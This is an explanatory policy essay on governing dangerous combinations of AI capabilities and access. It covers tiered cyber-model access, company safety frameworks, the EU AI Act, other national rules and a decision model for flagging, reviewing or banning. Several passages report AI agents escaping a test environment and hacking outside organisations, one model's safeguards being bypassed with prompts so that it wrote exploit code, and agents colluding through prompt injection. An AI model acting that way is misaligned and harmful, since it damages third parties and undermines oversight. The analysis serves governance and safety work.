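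Approved individuals and organisations can use either tier for authorised work. OpenAI verifies their identity, has them make legal declarations, limits what they may use the models for and monitors their activity. From September, it also required individual users to have hardware security keys, which make it harder for someone else to take over an account. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement what evidence an applicant needs or how many applicants it rejects.

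OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced work such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the guardrails around Sol, but this raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point because the model itself still refused. The version trained for Daybreak Red raised it by another 93 points. Knowing only that a customer has "trusted access" therefore reveals very little about what the model will do for them. The test covers the most sensitive requests, so Blue may still be useful for ordinary defensive work.

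Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. The pair is more like Sol with and without Daybreak Blue than like OpenAI's separately trained cybersecurity models. A test of the model's full capability applies to both products, but refusal rates must be measured separately for each. An attacker who completely defeated the safeguards on the more restricted product would have the same underlying capability as a user of the less restricted one.

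OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that all approved Red customers would get it over the following weeks. Astra and GPT-6 Cyber have the same Critical rating, but anyone with a suitable ChatGPT plan can use the restricted Astra, while only vetted customers can use GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI considers both the rating and what the model will refuse when deciding who gets access.

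These checks mostly cover the person and the account rather than the tools a customer connects. In August, OpenAI advised Daybreak customers to keep their models away from sensitive live systems and the open internet. It also "strongly" encouraged those using Codex to have its automatic review check risky actions instead of giving the model full access. Both were recommendations, so an approved customer could still have combined a model that rarely refuses with internet access, broad permissions and little supervision. The Hugging Face intrusion began with skilled agents and reduced safeguards inside OpenAI, where nobody's identity was in doubt.

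For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI has since added identity and account checks, more monitoring for rule-breaking, and more frequent check-ins from the model when a request involves high-risk behaviour, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

### An outside assessment of the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, compared twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

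| Area | Median score | Score using the best practice found on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |

Risk modelling, or working out how a risk could turn into harm, is part of the lowest-scoring area. Stelling and colleagues want companies to use it to justify their thresholds. A company would first state how much risk it accepts. It would then match each measurable level of danger to a required level of protection and explain why that protection keeps the remaining risk within the limit. If it can't provide the protection, it should pause.

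All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they would accept, often because they used terms such as "severe" without defining how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. Without an explanation of how features lead to harm, a company may set sensible thresholds for hacking and autonomy separately but have no basis for deciding how much lower each should be when an AI model has both.

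These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The assessment checks whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. The criteria build on an earlier framework from Siméon Campos, one of the assessors, and another team could reasonably weight them differently. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, including its commitment to pause, so its 34% score applies to an older version.

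Even so, some of the gaps are hard to explain by strict marking. Seven companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero. Several companies measured their risks relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry, much as small marginal risks can accumulate.

### The case for early access

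The main argument for tiered access is that defenders and attackers often need the same skills. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders can find and fix flaws before similar abilities become widely available. Defenders would lose that time if a company withheld a model from everyone, and attackers could start at once if it gave everyone full access.

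Some evidence suggests that defenders use the time well. CNA reports that OpenAI researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* gives examples from outside the company. Poland's computer emergency team found six flaws in MikroTik's router software and confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already seen. In a European review of 27 software projects, maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 possible flaws they assessed, though the reviewers also used other companies' models.

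These figures come from OpenAI or organisations it chose to highlight, and none shows how many flaws the same people would have found with an ordinary model. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect users until they install the fix.

A company can also revoke access if it approves the wrong person, though it can't recover an exploit that the customer has already saved.

### Imperfect checks and concentrated power

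Identity checks will let some attackers through. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them attackers, and the checks reject 95% of attackers and 10% of real defenders. The company approves 8,910 defenders and five attackers, and turns away 990 defenders. Five attackers may be acceptable if monitoring catches them quickly, but would be far too many if one could cause a disaster with a single exploit. Someone can also pass every check honestly and later lose control of the account, or give the model a badly chosen task.

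Stricter checks leave more defenders with models that refuse to help. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were already facing high refusal rates. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports some researchers' objection that even Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. This objection is weaker for a model well ahead of anything people can download, but it becomes stronger as open models improve, because a refusal then sets the defender back more and deprives the attacker of less.

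Tiers also give a company the power to decide who counts as a defender. OpenAI says it has provided its cybersecurity models to NATO and to agencies in several European countries. A large agency can negotiate with OpenAI, while an independent researcher or a small hospital can only apply. The August announcement doesn't describe any way for rejected applicants to appeal. A company may have good reasons not to explain a rejection publicly, but without an explanation, it is difficult for outsiders to tell whether the company acted out of caution, favouritism or commercial interest.

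Giving vetted defenders early access to hacking tools still seems better than giving everyone the same access, provided the company also controls what the model can reach. A weakness of this approach is that outsiders have limited ability to check whether the company does so.

### Who checks the companies

Even basic facts about a company's internal oversight can be in dispute. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and OpenAI replied that the team remained.

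In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the evaluators can see unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems, and can talk to the staff responsible. An outsider could learn much less from a published framework. Apollo, for instance, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

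In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they are getting less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects what readers can judge. The first assessments concentrate on training and internal use, so they may not show whether Daybreak approves the right customers.

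In December, OpenAI proposed capability limits that all the leading companies would share. Each company would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before exceeding a limit. OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But it calculates its perplexity figures with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. Perplexity also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and it would stay the same if someone gave the model a database key. OpenAI therefore wants to use it alongside other evaluations.

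## How do laws and official codes treat combinations of features?

Unlike thresholds that a company sets for itself and can rewrite, a law can bind every company in a market. Its drafters still have to choose what brings a system under review and who makes the judgement. The European Union's AI Act is the most useful example because it uses three approaches: a training compute threshold, a list of factors for judging individual models, and outright bans.

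### The AI Act's three devices

The compute figure applies to general-purpose AI models, which companies build into many products. EU law presumes that such a model presents "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Its provider must then assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm.

Anyone with the training records can apply this test, but compute only approximates capability. The count covers work that improves the model before release, such as pre-training and fine-tuning, so it doesn't change when a customer gives the model a database key or lets it run all night. More models also exceed the threshold as training budgets grow. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would face the systemic-risk duties. In a statement that accompanies the code in the Future of Life Institute's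 *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years.

The European Commission can also designate a model individually if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act and summarised in *Recital 111*, include the "number of business and end users" and the model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to". Under the annex, a model's reach is presumed to give it a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

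Officials must make an "overall assessment" of these criteria, so they could designate a model based on several factors together. In its guidance on AI agents, the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". This case-by-case review has the usual weakness of overall judgement, because the criteria have no weights. The assessment also covers a model, not one customer's arrangement of keys and tools.

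The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act apply regardless of a system's other merits. Many of them prohibit a function only in particular settings. Inferring people's emotions is illegal in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Predicting crime is illegal if the prediction rests solely on profiling. The ban on live facial recognition covers police use in public places, with some exceptions.

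Since 2 December 2026, a further ban has covered AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people who haven't consented. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide turnover.

None of these bans concerns the combination of hacking skill, network access and long unsupervised runs. The software firm's coding assistant could have its database key and internet connection and run overnight without violating any of them.

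### What the Code of Practice asks providers to assess

The Act sets out the systemic-risk duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The European Commission calls the Code a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

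The Code's Safety and Security chapter lists 37 possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other circumstances. They include hacking skill, a tendency to collude with other AI systems, access to tools, the level of human oversight, how the provider releases the model, and how easily an attacker could remove its guardrails. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the Code's attention to propensities and tool access as an advance on companies' existing practice.

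The chapter applies to providers of models, not to companies that build systems from them. But one of its opening principles is that a provider's assessment should cover the surrounding system as far as is reasonably foreseeable. That includes the system's architecture, other software that might contain the model, and the computing power available while the model runs.

A full assessment has four steps:

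1. **Identification:** the provider lists the systemic risks its model could pose, examines their sources and writes scenarios for each. Four risks are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. **Analysis:** it gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works out the paths by which harm could happen, and estimates the probability and severity.
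3. **Acceptance:** it compares the results with tiers it has defined, leaving a safety margin, and decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable.
4. **Mitigation:** if they aren't, it withholds or restricts the model, adds safeguards and starts again.

The provider must finish this process before putting the model on the EU market. It also runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, which may include a change in who can use the model or in the model's affordances.

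The Code does not clearly require providers to assess combinations, but it defines a source of risk as a factor that might cause harm "alone or in combination with other factors". A good scenario would include several factors. For example, a provider writing a scenario about agents escaping through a shared download service would have to consider the agents' skill, network access and missing safeguards together. The Code's duty to judge overall risk also goes further than most company frameworks.

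But the provider chooses the scenarios, and these steps include no instruction to check pairs or larger groups of sources. The 37 sources make 666 pairs, so some selection is unavoidable. Providers must define the tiers by capability and may add propensities, risk estimates or other measures. A company could therefore complete all four steps with thresholds that don't depend on access.

One exemption in the Code is based on marginal risk. A provider doesn't have to protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one. Each release of a stronger open model therefore extends the exemption to additional closed models.

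### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) describes such requests as a step before any formal investigation.

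In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. Lawyers argued that the AI Act's research exemption puts testing outside the office's authority.

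A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico read the exemption more narrowly. The official accepted that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Even if the courts agree, the Act would apply only after isolation had failed. It would not have covered OpenAI's choice to run skilled agents with few safeguards next to a shared package service until the agents got out. The Code is broader because signatories agree to manage systemic risk during development as well, but signing is voluntary.

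On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies more questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which were in Europe and which models were involved. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. This is a serious problem because the law relies heavily on what providers report about themselves.

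Virkkunen said investigations could still follow, so the "investigation" reported in October seems to have been information gathering. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter summarises an open letter in which campaign groups and researchers urged the EU to use all its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market, and to develop ways of checking providers' claims.

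### Singapore and China

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. Under this framework, the organisation that plans to deploy an agent assesses how much damage it could do, given its access to sensitive data and outside systems and whether its actions are reversible. The organisation also assesses how likely damage is, given the agent's autonomy and the complexity of the task. It then limits the agent's tools and permissions and decides which actions need human approval.

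This suits the software firm better than the EU Code does, because the reviewer also holds the credentials. The firm would assess the database key and the overnight shift together. But the framework is voluntary and sets no point at which a combination becomes unacceptable.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, grades risk in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) by the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent the system is and how widely people use it. A less intelligent system that helps run a power grid could therefore get a higher risk grade than a more intelligent one in a small office. Tool access is not a separate criterion, although an assessor could consider it as part of the setting.

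This framework is also guidance. China's binding rules for generative AI have a simpler trigger. If a service offered to the public could shape opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. This trigger combines function with reach but does not cover what the system can do on a user's behalf.

### The United States

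The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence about marginal risk and be ready to act.

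President Trump revoked the executive order behind that report in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, encouraged open models. Some of the monitoring has happened anyway. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 provide the kind of evidence NTIA wanted, but CAISI is not a regulator and can't stop a release. NTIA's plan also assumed that the government would notice a danger early enough to act before it arrived. Open models' hacking scores rose so fast in the summer of 2026 that there may be little time to act, and an American restriction would not bind a Chinese developer.

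California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The definition combines harmful conduct with autonomy in one kind of incident, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

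California's law also requires those developers to address risks from using their models internally, so it doesn't have the kind of research gap that is in dispute in Europe. But its threshold for harm is very high, and the Hugging Face intrusion fell far below it. New York's RAISE Act, which places similar duties on large developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The main recent federal step is the voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might well notice a dangerous combination, but the accord lets the company decide what to do about it. Federal policy may change now that Democrats have won both chambers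 of Congress in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises.

| Law or code | What triggers review | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk duties | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | The provider, but the AI Office can intervene |
| Singapore's framework for agents | A plan to deploy an agent | The deploying organisation |
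| China's risk-grading framework | No fixed trigger | Whoever applies the guidance |
| China's rules for generative AI | A public service that could shape opinion | The Cyberspace Administration, through registration |
| California's law | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million for the main duties | The developer, under its published framework |
| White House accord | A company's signature | The company, with an outside auditor |

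### When several parties assemble the combination

The AI Act gives duties mainly to providers, who develop a model or system and put it on the market, and to deployers, who use a system in their work. A dangerous combination may involve several of each. Suppose a vendor builds the coding assistant on another company's model, and the software firm then connects its own keys:

- **The model's provider** should consider foreseeable uses of the model. But under the Code, it documents how others have built the model into systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". It has no way of knowing about the firm's database key.
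- **The vendor** would have to manage the whole system's risks if the law classed the assistant as high-risk. It probably doesn't, because the high-risk list covers areas such as recruitment, credit and policing. Even for systems on that list, The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains, the duties start only on 2 December 2027.
- **The software firm** is a deployer, and it too has few duties under the Act unless the system is high-risk. Data-protection law does require it to keep customer records secure.

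So the firm could be liable for a leak, but nobody has a duty under the AI Act to assess the key, the internet access and the night shift together. Connecting the key doesn't make the firm the model's provider either. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company generally becomes the provider when it modifies a model using more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and connecting a tool uses no training compute.

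Supervision can also be split between authorities. Mondaq explains that the AI Office oversees general-purpose models and the systems that the same company builds on them, while national authorities oversee most other systems. If the firm used OpenAI's Codex with an OpenAI model, the AI Office would supervise both. If it used another vendor's assistant with the same model, tools and keys, the risk would be the same, but the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the assistant.

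The Act handles high-risk systems better. A substantial modification can require a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the law's requirements), so adding a powerful tool might trigger one. A deployer that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose can also take on the provider's duties. These rules address dangers that a later party creates, but they don't help with an ordinary coding assistant.

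Divided responsibility doesn't explain every gap. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI controlled the model, tools, running time and safeguards. The legal dispute was about whether the Act covers testing at all, so clearer rules for deployers would have made no difference.

For products, the most practical change would be to make the organisation that adds a feature responsible for checking it against the existing ones. Only the software firm knows about both the key and the night shift. It would need test results from developers and vendors, though, and Staufer and colleagues found that few publish safety tests of the agent itself. A legal duty on the firm would therefore have to come with a duty on its suppliers to provide those results.

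## When should a combination be flagged, reviewed or banned?

Suppose the software firm does check each new feature against the old ones, and finds that the database key, internet access and the night shift together could lead to the loss of its customer records. It can log the combination and let the assistant continue, have someone review this particular case, or ban the combination for all its assistants.

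### What each response does well, and how it fails

A flag takes little effort and stops no useful work. After a year of flags, the firm knows how many of its assistants have all three features and how often they caused trouble. For a combination that nobody has seen before, this information may be more useful than a hasty ban. But somebody has to act on the flag in time. OpenAI's staff investigated an alert in June 2026 and let the run continue. A programmer who reads a 3 a.m. alert at nine may be too late to act on it.

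A reviewer can consider facts that the rules don't cover, such as a test database containing only invented customers, and can attach conditions to an approval. But good reviews take time from people who understand both the model and the business, and two reviewers may disagree. Reviewers can also be pressured. A manager who wants the assistant running by Monday can ask again after a refusal, while nobody contests an approval. If each review has an independent 20% chance of approving a harmful case, a manager who asks up to three times has a 49% chance of getting it approved. Anthropic's study of approval prompts suggests that repetition also makes reviewers careless.

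A bright-line rule is quick to apply. Teams know whether something is allowed before they build it, and a junior programmer can refuse a request without having to win a debate. But the rule also blocks harmless uses, and people redesign their systems around its wording. If the firm bans "overnight" work, a team can start the assistant at 6 a.m., four hours before anyone looks at it. If the firm bans internet access, a team can connect a package service that reaches the internet. Both teams may mean no harm and sincerely believe they are complying.

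### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have studied this choice in detail. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of how to write laws, distinguishes rules from standards by when the law's requirements are decided. With a rule, such as a speed limit, lawmakers decide in advance, whereas with a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, a court decides after the event. The AI Act's compute figure is a rule in this sense.

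Rules usually cost more to create than standards but less to interpret and apply, so the choice depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Suppose a good rule about database keys would cost £20,000 to work out. If checking a request against the rule costs £10 and reviewing it from scratch costs £50, the rule pays for itself after 500 requests. A firm with four assistants should probably review each request from scratch, but a cloud provider with a million customers should write the rule.

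Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to obey the law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. A programmer who can look up a rule can design the assistant to comply with it, but one who has to predict a reviewer's opinion may guess wrong or not try.

Kaplow treats a test's level of detail as a separate question from when the test is set, so a rule can be more detailed than a standard. The firm could write a rule with a dozen conditions about keys, networks and hours, while a reviewer with ten minutes per case might use a much simpler test. This weakens the common complaint that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct.

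Pre-deployment review doesn't fit either category neatly, because the reviewer applies a standard but does so before anyone acts. The team has to wait for an answer rather than guess it. A flag is closer to an ordinary legal standard, since people judge the case afterwards. That can work if the damage is repairable and whoever caused it can pay, but it works badly for stolen customer records.

### A decision model

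A simple model shows how the best response changes with the danger. Suppose many teams ask to use the same combination, and a share *q* of these cases would turn out to be harmful. A harmless case brings a benefit *B*, and a harmful one causes a loss *L*. The average value of each response, per case, is:

- **Ban:** 0
- **Review:** (1 − q)(1 − f)B − qmL − c
- **Flag:** (1 − q)B − q(1 − r)L − k

Reviewers wrongly refuse a share *f* of harmless cases and miss a share *m* of harmful ones, and each review costs *c*. A flag lets every harmless case go ahead. It also lets every harmful case start, but staff who respond to it can still avert a share *r* of the loss. Each flag costs *k*.

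In this invented example, B = 1 and L = 1,000, which could stand for £1,000 of saved work and a £1 million loss. The other values are f = 0.1, m = 0.2, c = 0.05, r = 0.5 and k = 0.01. If one case in a thousand is harmful, review yields 0.899 in benefits. Subtracting 0.2 for missed harms and 0.05 for the reviewer's time leaves 0.649. A flag yields 0.999 − 0.5 − 0.01 = 0.489.

| Share of harmful cases (q) | Ban | Review | Flag | Best response |
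|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.830 | 0.940 | Flag |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.649 | 0.489 | Review |
| 0.01 | 0 | −1.159 | −4.020 | Ban |

With these values, a flag is best if fewer than about one case in 2,100 is harmful, review is best between that rate and about one in 240, and a ban is best above that. Review is therefore best only within a roughly ninefold range of *q*, and few firms could estimate *q* that accurately. After 300 cases without harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (by the rule of thumb used earlier), so any of the three options could still be best. The firm would need about 6,400 cases without harm to be reasonably confident that a flag was enough.

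If the harm is irreversible, *r* falls to 0. The flag's values become 0.890, −0.011 and −9.020, so flagging is still best at one harmful case in 10,000 but is now slightly worse than a ban at one in 1,000. The firm should now switch from flagging to reviewing at one harmful case in 5,700, rather than one in 2,100. The point for switching from reviewing to banning stays the same, because the formula includes no recovery from harmful cases that reviewers miss.

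The model assumes that enforcing a ban is free and that everyone obeys it, but some teams would redesign their systems to get around it. It also assumes that forgoing a system does no damage, which is wrong if, say, a hospital's security staff lose a tool that attackers still have. An average loss doesn't show whether a single loss would bankrupt the firm. The values of *f*, *m* and *r* also vary, since a rushed reviewer misses more and a tired night team averts less.

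The most serious omission is probably that the benefit and the loss fall on different people. If customers bear 90% of the harm, a firm that counts only its own losses will set *L* at 100 instead of 1,000. The flag then looks better than review at one harmful case in 1,000 (0.94 against 0.83), and review looks better than the ban at one in 100 (0.64 against 0). In both cases the firm would choose too weak a response even with correct arithmetic, which is a good reason for someone outside the firm to set the limits.

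### Forbidding one person from holding two permissions

Computer security has long used bans on combinations of permissions. A clerk who can add a supplier to a company's accounts and also approve payments can invent a supplier and pay himself. Companies prevent this through separation of duty, which lets a person hold either permission but not both. Access-control software can enforce this rule.

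The ban can be static, so that the clerk can never hold both permissions, or dynamic, so that he can hold both but can't use them in the same session. Either form can cover larger groups of roles. Administrators list a set of roles and a number *n*, and nobody may hold *n* or more of them or, in the dynamic form, use *n* or more in the same session. For the clerk, the set contains two roles and *n* is two. Meta's Rule of Two has the same structure as the dynamic form, with a set of three properties and *n* equal to three.

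These bans work because the fraud needs both permissions, the list of forbidden sets is short, and software can check for them without human judgement. Organisations that use them accept some inconvenience. In an office with only one clerk, the owner may allow the combination and read the payment records personally, which amounts to an exception with a flag.

Separation of duty fails when people collude. Two clerks with one permission each can still commit the fraud together, though each has to find a willing partner and risk exposure. AI agents may not face that obstacle. If the software firm gives one agent the database key and another the internet connection, but lets them share a folder, a prompt injection can make the second agent request the records from the first. The firm would have to apply the ban to the whole group of agents that can exchange information. It would also have to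 forbid any single agent from granting permissions, since that agent could give itself the forbidden combination.

### Reviewing risky biological research

US policy on dangerous biology shows how a combination can trigger a review, and how hard it is to replace lists with judgement. *Dual Use Research Of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), describes policies from 2012 and 2014 that paired 15 agents with seven categories of experiment, making 105 combinations. A project came under the policies only if it involved both a listed agent and a listed kind of experiment.

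The US government's *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) widened the lists and set three conditions for the broader of its two categories:

1. The research involves a listed agent.
2. Experts would reasonably expect one of nine listed outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or resistant to treatment.
3. The institution or the funding agency judges that someone could misuse the results to do serious harm, with little or no modification.

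The two lists pick out the projects that need closer review. A company could do the same for AI by listing capabilities, such as expert hacking, and affordances, such as open internet access, and calling in a reviewer for any system with at least one item from each list. Its lists would miss some dangers. Under the 2024 policy, scientists were asked to watch for risky work involving unlisted agents or experiments, because the policy's lists had the same limitation.

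On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, an executive order called for the policy to be revised or replaced and suspended some research in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered. The White House missed its deadline for the new policy. A former contractor who had reviewed drafts told Reason (2025) there was no practical reason for the delay.

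The US government published the replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, on 20 July 2026. It drops the list of agents and covers any biological agent that can cause harm. Federal agencies may not fund "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". If a project has only the potential for such an outcome, an independent panel must first confirm that it falls outside the ban. The panel should answer within 90 days, or within 30 if senior officials put the project forward because of a declared emergency or a critical national security need.

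This ban has no clear boundary. A scientist has to decide whether a risk is "substantial" or merely potential and, under a footnote in the definition, weigh possible medical benefits against the harm. If she fails to recognise and report forbidden work, she and her institution can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding. Because the rule is vague and the penalty severe, cautious researchers will probably avoid some legitimate work.

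SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording will complicate the rules. One long-standing supporter, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, said the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

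Huxiu adds that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The 2024 policy had left the tuberculosis bacterium off the list for its broader category, so here the old list was more precise than the judgement that replaced it. The suspension is temporary, lasting until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review system, but it has already continued for more than a year.

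To address this problem, *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, recommends that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria for what counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. This would bring back some of the precision of a rule, and the paper suggests that clearer criteria would help both human experts and AI systems carry out the reviews.

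The 2026 policy also allows the panel to audit up to 25% of the declarations in which researchers say that their work is not covered. Audits like this are a useful check on any scheme that relies on self-reporting. The policy exempts purely computational research unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Someone can therefore use software to design a new pathogen without a review, but the policy applies once a proposal combines the design with plans to make the pathogen in a laboratory. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow the same procedures.

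### Do commitments hold under pressure?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its Responsible Scaling Policy's pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

The argument for removing the pledge is that a company that stops alone may achieve very little and may let a less careful rival take the lead. This is reasonable, but it applies most strongly when several companies are close to building something dangerous, which is also when a pause would matter most. A pledge that a company can drop at that point doesn't protect the public much. Anthropic had written the pledge itself and needed nobody's permission to change it. We can't tell from one case how other companies would behave, though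 they face the same incentive.

Governments can impose limits that a company can't rewrite, but these may be blunt. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, to selected partners only, Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

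Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In the decision model, this raised the share of harmless uses refused to 100%. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop essentially all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

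Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that all eight other models the company tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from that finding, although it says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon.

The restriction lasted 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped it after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. It had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but stops more harmless coding requests, a common side effect of reducing missed harms.

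The reversal could mean that the government gave way to a large company and its customers, or that the temporary ban allowed time for a review and the review worked. The public facts fit both explanations because the government had published no threshold for imposing or ending the ban. The order therefore lacked the main advantage of a rule, which is that people can find out in advance what to avoid.

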